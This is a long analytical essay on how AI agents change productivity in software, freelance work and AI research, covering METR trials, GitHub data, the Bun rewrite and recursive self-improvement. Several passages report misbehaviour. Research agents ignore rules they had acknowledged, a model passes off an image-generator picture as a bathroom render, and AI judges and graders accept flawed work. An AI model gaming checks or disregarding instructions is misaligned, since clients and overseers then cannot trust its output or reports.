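METR thinks the new estimates are too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer had two tasks like that and eight that take 5 hours either way, AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 44. But if the developer held back those two tasks, the trial would show no saving.

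Other developers refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some of them. Their reluctance shows that they like working with AI. It is weaker evidence that AI makes them faster, since developers in the first trial liked AI enough to misjudge its effect on their speed by 39 percentage points.

### What people say about their own productivity

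Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value and speed of their work. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording, and 3 times for speed. The gap makes sense if people use agents for things like dashboards, which would have taken a long time by hand but don't matter much.

On one question, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The rise is roughly what one would expect if better models made people more productive, but developers in the first trial, which was running in March 2025, were slower with AI. They were a different group, so this doesn't prove the survey wrong, though METR has other reasons to doubt it. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look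 at the public output of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

METR (2026) also used records of its staff's work with Claude Code to estimate time savings. For seven people in January 2026, the estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they gave the agent. The author believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because saving nine tenths of the time on some tasks doesn't make a person's whole output ten times as valuable.

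### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set several hundred engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a set of code changes that a developer proposes, and *merging* it adds the changes to the shared code, normally after a colleague has reviewed them. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

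The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The number of pull requests opened per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The share that got merged fell from 91% to 85%, so merged pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of about 1.95. On the company's own measure, which also includes engineers who merged nothing in a given month, output rose by a factor of 2.31.

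AI probably didn't cause all of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. This may be too low, because the method removes the effect of anything that affected everyone in the same month, which could include part of the steep rise in AI use across the company in early 2026. With other methods, the average effect since adoption ranges from 14% to 42%.

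The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, but the data can't show whether some of the extra fixes repair mistakes in the new code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

It is harder to tell whether better models were responsible. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose to about 90%, and rose fastest after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Each developer's output rose by only about 12% when they adopted AI, but it kept growing and had doubled after nine months. The later growth may have come from developers learning to use the tools or from the tools improving. When He and colleagues tested for an effect from a made-up model release in August 2025, they found one as large as those of the real releases,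 so their data can't separate the two explanations.

Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial, in mature projects, fits this pattern. The pattern also suggests that large companies may be slower to adopt agents partly because the agents are less useful to them, not only because of legal and security reviews.

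Reviewers had more work because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company let software do more of the reviewing. If review capacity had been fixed, a queue would have built up and the company would have shipped little more than before. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left at least one written comment on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

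So the slowest step sped up within months, which supports those who expect firms to reorganise around AI. It is unclear whether quality fell as a result. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise, but He and colleagues had no data on outages, hidden defects or how easy the code will be to maintain. A firm that can't reduce human code review, such as a bank, would still have the review queue.

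Running costs were not much of an obstacle here. By April 2026 the average developer was using $856 of Claude Code a month. If AI caused 14 of that month's 44 pull requests, as the main estimate implies, each extra pull request cost about $61 in tokens. That is about the cost of half an hour of an engineer's time at the $120 an hour in METR's chart.

Human code review has become less common elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests with traces of AI were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early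 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell to 40%.

### From code written to software released

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through to releases, the packaged versions that users install. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request usually contains one or more.

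| Output | Autocomplete | Agent working alongside the developer | Agent working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

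The headline comparison, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, exaggerates the gap a little because only the commit figure includes agents working alone. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 145%, which still leaves a very large gap.

Demirer and colleagues explain it with a weak-link model. At each stage, people combine what comes from the stage before with work of their own. The autocomplete results fit best if the earlier stage has a weight of 0.75, human work has a weight of 0.25, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25. (Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3 for the whole economy.) If output at one stage grows by a factor $g$, the standard formula then gives the growth at the next stage as

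$$\left(0.75\,g^{-3}+0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives increases of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and, for releases, 9%, close to the measured values. Even if the number of lines had grown without limit, releases would have risen by less than 10%, so by this account a tool that only wrote still more code could have added almost nothing to releases in 2022.

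Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, more than an unlimited supply of code could in this model, so they must have helped with some of the later steps too. More capable tools did get more software released, mostly by doing more kinds of work, which is how Amdahl's law predicts greater intelligence will help. The model is very simple, as its authors stress, and they fitted it to six numbers, so its details are less reliable than the pattern in the table.

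The timing of the gains also suggests that better models caused them. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits fell from an early peak and levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 arrived. People who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model didn't change for months, saw no such rise. This is better evidence than He and colleagues could get from one company, and it matches Karpathy's account of December 2025. But the data end only weeks after Opus 4.5 came out, and Claude Code itself was also improving.

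Some of the gap between code and releases may not be a loss. A release can contain more than it used to, which the number of releases doesn't show. Releases also come later than the code in them, and their number rose gradually, so some of the effect may not have appeared within 30 weeks. Agents also write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines.

Busy periods could also be mistaken for an effect of AI, because people tend to take up new tools when they start a project. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose by 23% with Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if timing explained that whole 23%, most of the 109% rise with agents would remain.

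Finally, the three economists examined whether people used the new software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome browser extensions more than doubled. But each month's new apps, taken together, attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than those of earlier months had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

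Demirer and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the extra apps brought users little benefit. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that gets at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that get ten ratings still rises by a third. App stores also leave out most software that companies write for themselves and all the small programs that people like Karpathy make for their own use. The flat totals do rule out a large increase in popular new apps. The cause could be poor quality, or people may have only so much attention for new apps, in which case better models wouldn't help.

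### How much agents do alone

Agents spread quickly in software development. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of agents and estimated that 16–23% had adopted them, only months after such tools became common. Most of these agents probably work under close supervision, like those in the February 2026 study of agents in real use.

Results from GitHub suggest that agents added less when they worked alone than when they worked alongside developers. For the most active quarter of developers, agents working alongside them raised commits by 62%, while agents working alone added 7%. Developers may not have trusted the agents with more work on their own, or may not have had time to review more. The agents dated from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones might do better.

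Those obstacles were unusually small in a May 2026 project to rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript code that has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose rules prevent many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that agents translated its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with about 64 working at once at the peak. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

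Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At $120 an hour, they would have cost about $720,000. He also says the team would never have done it and would have kept fixing the crashes one by one, so the saving is partly hypothetical. Sumner is an interested party, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

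Other things besides the model helped make this possible. Bun already had tests that make well over a million checks on Linux. The team had written them in a different language from both the old and new code, so they worked on the new version unchanged. The agents could also use the old code to see exactly what the new code should do. Two other agents, instructed to look for faults, reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the changes and not the author's reasoning. Claude Code supplied a scaffold for running dozens of agents together, which Sumner says he would otherwise have had to build.

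He still spent most of the 11 days watching over the agents. In the first large run, they began to undo one another's work within about two minutes, and he had to change their instructions. When something kept going wrong, he corrected the process rather than the code. The new version passed every test on all platforms before he merged it. It removed 128 old bugs but introduced at least 19 new ones, which the team has since fixed.

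Sumner merged the code on 14 May. On 19 July, Willison found that the new version was already running inside Claude Code, apparently on millions of devices, but that Bun had not yet put it into an ordinary release. The code had taken 11 days to write, but most users were still waiting for it more than two months after the merge. Much of that time presumably went on the security reviews and further testing that Sumner describes. Few companies have such complete tests for their software, and those that don't would probably have to wait longer or do much more of the checking by hand.

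### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the best measure of finished work outside software. Its top score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in mid-2026. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder give 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index consists of 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work. Scale AI, which helped create it, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and costs about $200.

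Part of the rise is due to changes in how the models were run. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models stronger scaffolds that could operate ordinary desktop programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Comparing the two newest Anthropic models removes most of the effect of these changes, because both ran in Claude Code with the same additions. The share of acceptable projects roughly doubled, from 8.3% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, and this comparison comes close to applying the marginal test directly.

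Fable 5 also had a larger budget, $150 per project compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, because its tokens cost more. If every run had used its whole budget, an accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8, not including the cost of checking the work. The projects paid about $600 on average. Most runs probably cost less than the limit, but an accepted project may not have been cheaper with the better model.

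Checking the results was hard. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models. On newer models it accepted far too many projects, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's when people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to deliver a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. It made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, which current agents do badly. So a client who relied on an AI judge would have accepted a lot of bad work, and people needed some of the skills of the trade to check it properly.

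Success on these projects didn't fall as they got longer. Agents finished some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Much of this work seems to be held back because agents lack a needed ability, not because small errors pile up over a long task.

The index measures what agents could do, not how much freelance work they have taken over. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. They expect AI to become more useful as scores on such benchmarks rise, but don't think a high score would mean AI could do all the work of a profession. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants, while agents tested on the index get that in a written brief.

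### What firms report, and what they spend

Evidence about ordinary firms comes mainly from surveys. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of large companies said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. On the face of it, this supports the view that models can do more than firms are able to use.

But a yes-or-no question about profit can't show whether the effect grew at firms that already saw one. Competition may also lead firms to pass the benefit on to customers as lower prices, and new systems usually cost money before they save any. The answers are also managers' impressions, and METR's first trial shows how wrong people can be about a tool they use themselves.

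The share of US firms that use AI rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey of firms of all sizes. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five years to reach half of all firms. That is fast compared with electrification but slow compared with the models, which changed several times in those eight months. A firm that uses AI once in a while counts the same as one that has rebuilt its work around it, so the share is a poor measure of how much work AI does. It also doesn't show whether the other 78% are slow to adopt AI or have found nothing worth using.

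Some of the disappointment is with the agents themselves. In July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Meta builds its own models and has plenty of computing power and skilled engineers, so slow purchasing or high token prices are unlikely to explain his view. But this is one executive's opinion, and his expectations may have been too high.

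AI companies' revenue, by contrast, is evidence that customers are using the technology. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's revenue grew roughly a hundredfold between 2023 and 2025. Customers don't usually increase their spending that fast on something they can't use, and buying a product costs them money, unlike answering a survey. The growth is also hard to reconcile with the idea that organisations always take years to adopt a new technology.

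Growth in AI revenue is weak evidence of how much more work gets done. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold per developer in nine months, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. If other customers are similar, revenue can grow more than ten times as fast as output. The spending is also easy to justify because it started so low. At $120 an hour, $856 buys about seven hours of an engineer's time, so a productivity gain of less than 5% is enough to cover the cost.

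## Whether research itself is short of intelligence

AI companies use the same kind of agents to build their next models, and few outsiders can slow them down. If more intelligence immediately speeds up any kind of work, it should speed up theirs, and the effect could compound as each model helps build a better one.

Suppose a researcher at such a company has an idea for training models more efficiently. Somebody has to write the code and use chips to test the idea on small models. The researcher then judges whether any gain will carry over to a large one. A full training run takes weeks or months, so the company can't test every idea on a large model. An agent can write the code in minutes, but it can't shorten the training run. It can help choose experiments and interpret results only if its judgement is good enough.

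*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs 10%. Experiments now have to share that computing power with agents. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

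### Whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips

Suppose an AI company could run ten times as many AI researchers with the same number of chips for experiments. The researchers might get more out of each chip by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping hopeless runs early and testing ideas on smaller models. But some ideas work only on large models, and to test those, the extra researchers would mostly have to wait for chips.

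How much more researchers would add depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another and also determines how far weak links hold back an economy. If researchers and chips are equally important and the number of chips is fixed, then with an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would at most double the amount of research. With an elasticity of 2, ten times as many researchers would produce 4.3 times as much research, and a hundred times as many would produce 30 times as much.

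The main attempt to measure whether researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu in 2025, gave conflicting answers. They fitted two models to data on how leading AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. In the first model, researchers and computing power are substitutes. In the second, which allows for the growing size of the best AI models, they are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

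The results conflict because they rest on different ways of counting experiments. AI companies have far more computing power than they had ten years ago, but their best models are also far larger. If a small experiment is as informative as ever, companies can now run far more of them. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the best model, the extra computing power has added far fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams get or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

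Chips may also limit progress by determining how much a new algorithm helps. In earlier work, Gundlach and others found that better algorithms had cut the cost of large training runs by a factor of about 2.5 a year, compared with 1.5 for small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm helps only if the company also has more chips to train with, so cleverer researchers with a fixed supply would soon stop making progress. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers who expected a fixed supply might look for different ones.

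### When progress would sustain its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out when AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company hired nobody and bought no chips. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and in the simplest version of their model it requires

$$r\times e\times c>1$$

Here $c$ is how much algorithmic improvements raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, and $r$ is how strongly research effort improves the algorithms. They put $c$ at about 6.5 and $r$ at about 1, so $e$ has to be more than about 15% per point.

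By these estimates, models gain about 7 points when algorithms become three times as efficient. If each point raises research effort by 15%, those 7 points nearly triple it. Historically, effort had to triple each year for algorithms to triple in efficiency each year. At the 15% threshold, the company could therefore keep up its old pace without new people or chips, and above it, progress would speed up.

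Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high.

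The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on uncertain inputs. The paper assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cites an estimate of ten times. With that figure, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than the paper assumes since companies started running so many agents, which would raise the threshold.

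An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 Anthropic's staff said its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% per point, a doubling takes five points, so these answers would meet the condition if the newer model scores less than five points above Mythos 5. But METR, which reported the answers, considers them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The polls were informal, staff put little effort into answering, and making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

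Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. If a training run needs two processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the run still costs as much as the other process. Some improvements are also limited, since a program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in spurts.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

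In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. On Epoch AI's scale, which Anthropic used, a model leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

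Anthropic reported these figures about itself, using its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The figures also measure who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times.

Code output is no better a guide. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what this implies if every result needs a fixed amount of code and of other work. If coding used to take half of the engineers' time, even instant coding could then only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that coding used to take at least seven eighths of their time or that each result now uses more code. The second seems much more likely.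 Anthropic says that human code review became its constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of people. A staff survey is not a good substitute. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

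Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose during the autumn. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says the September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A later report on Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's November figure, 1.9 times the pace before October 2025, is higher mainly because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

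METR's finding does not clearly contradict what Anthropic said in August. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in speed from 1 to 1.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than double. The speed-up compared with no AI at all would be slightly larger, because Claude was already helping a little before October 2025. METR estimates overall that progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

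METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. This is the best evidence so far that AI research was short of intelligence, or at least skilled labour, and not only chips. It doesn't show that AI researchers can replace chips, because the supply of chips wasn't fixed. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

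According to thezvi, the result surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The finding is therefore unlikely to reflect METR's own expectations, but it could still be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

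Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

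### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, suggest that its agents still need a lot of help. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people also had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

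An agent that reliably finishes only short tasks alone can still do days of useful work if a researcher is there to correct it. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's data, an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on real research tasks without help, therefore does not rule out using an agent as a research intern. But the researcher's attention limits how many such projects can run at once, and a more capable model would relieve that limit only if it needed fewer corrections.

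### Research questions without a score

Agents' weaknesses are easier to see when they have no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The group gave each question to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional chips for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

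They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

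The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the researchers' own first ideas, but gave them up after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not work. One of the original researchers called this "a huge leap".

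The agents had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing a better experiment or starting again. Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent. So they didn't fail for lack of code, criticism or money, and better judgement would have helped these two projects much more than faster engineering.

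Some of the failures look more like unreliability, such as when the agents acknowledged rules about page length and exploration time but later ignored them. But the main faults recurred in every run, which points to a missing ability rather than random slips. Opus 4.8 made the same mistakes and wrote much worse papers in earlier trials without extended reasoning, so extended reasoning helped, but not enough. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively think that more reasoning might help further but that more time or money would not.

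They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, in case the first scaffold was to blame. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a suitable real dataset. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It also produced no novel result.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they might have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. Some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and the team acknowledges that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research, and stronger models have come out since.

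The study also leaves open how much AI progress depends on such questions. If companies can improve their models mostly by raising well-defined scores, agents with poor judgement could still speed up that work a lot. That would explain how METR found a near doubling of progress at Anthropic within months of these rejections.

### When results arrive faster than people can check them

In mathematics, checking can quickly become the slow step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

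If a specialist needed one week to check each manuscript, the whole set would take about 14 working years. Lean removes most of this work for the proofs it covers, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether a correct theorem is worth knowing. Discussing a claimed AI proof of a conjecture in the theory of quantum computing, Anthropic co-founder Clark described automated researchers producing results "which need to then be understood by humans".

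Most ideas in AI research can't be checked automatically, as Lean checks proofs. To find out whether a new training method works, a company usually has to train a model with it. If agents produced 722 promising methods in a month, the company would need the chips to test them or a researcher with the judgement to pick the best few. A more intelligent model could help by proposing fewer bad ideas, but ten times as many ideas of the same quality would mostly leave more of them waiting to be tested.

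### Whether AI would improve only on its own tests

AI can improve very quickly where a computer can check the results, but perhaps only at what the computer measures. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI that improved itself inside a data centre, cut off from the economy, would improve in this way. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

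Reed starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. Programs are text, so the internet contains the work of programming itself, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. He compares training on these to training AlphaZero, the chess program, on commentary instead of games. He says methods that learn from fewer examples wouldn't help if there are no examples.

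Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap. An AI that has never negotiated a real contract can't tell whether its simulated negotiations are realistic, so it can't tell whether it is improving. In some fields the information doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows which product customers will prefer until they can buy it. As evidence that automatic scores can mislead, Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software bug fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench.

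Narayanan also thinks agents will have to learn from real use, but Reed applies the idea to AI research itself. An automated researcher might try to invent a method for learning new jobs quickly, which would make its lack of experience matter much less. Reed answers that the researcher couldn't compare two such methods without a varied set of real problems to test them on. He admits that parts of his case are guesswork.

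One reply is that some research goals need no outside feedback. If an agent finds a way to train a model of the same quality with half the computing power, the saving is real, and a program can measure it. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples in which developers report that agents beat people. In one, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model. In another, they improved the training of a strong model supervised by a weaker one.

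Reed could accept all of this, since his claim is about abilities outside coding and AI research. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce value in the wider economy. In their model, only the narrow ones have to grow for the feedback loop to work. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. AI research could then move much faster while AI improved slowly at messier jobs. But they also think the gains could spill over into broad capabilities, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn efficiently from a few examples during use.

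The isolated data centre is also an extreme case. AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, and their agents do work with real consequences in the companies' own businesses. Reed's argument is therefore weaker for office work that companies can observe every day than for fields where customers won't share their data or where results take years to appear, as with a new drug.

METR's near doubling can't settle the question, because it comes from an index of easily checked tasks. METR also tested whether models could design a new AI evaluation, which is closer to what Reed has in mind. Models improved at this within about a year but have not yet produced a useful design.
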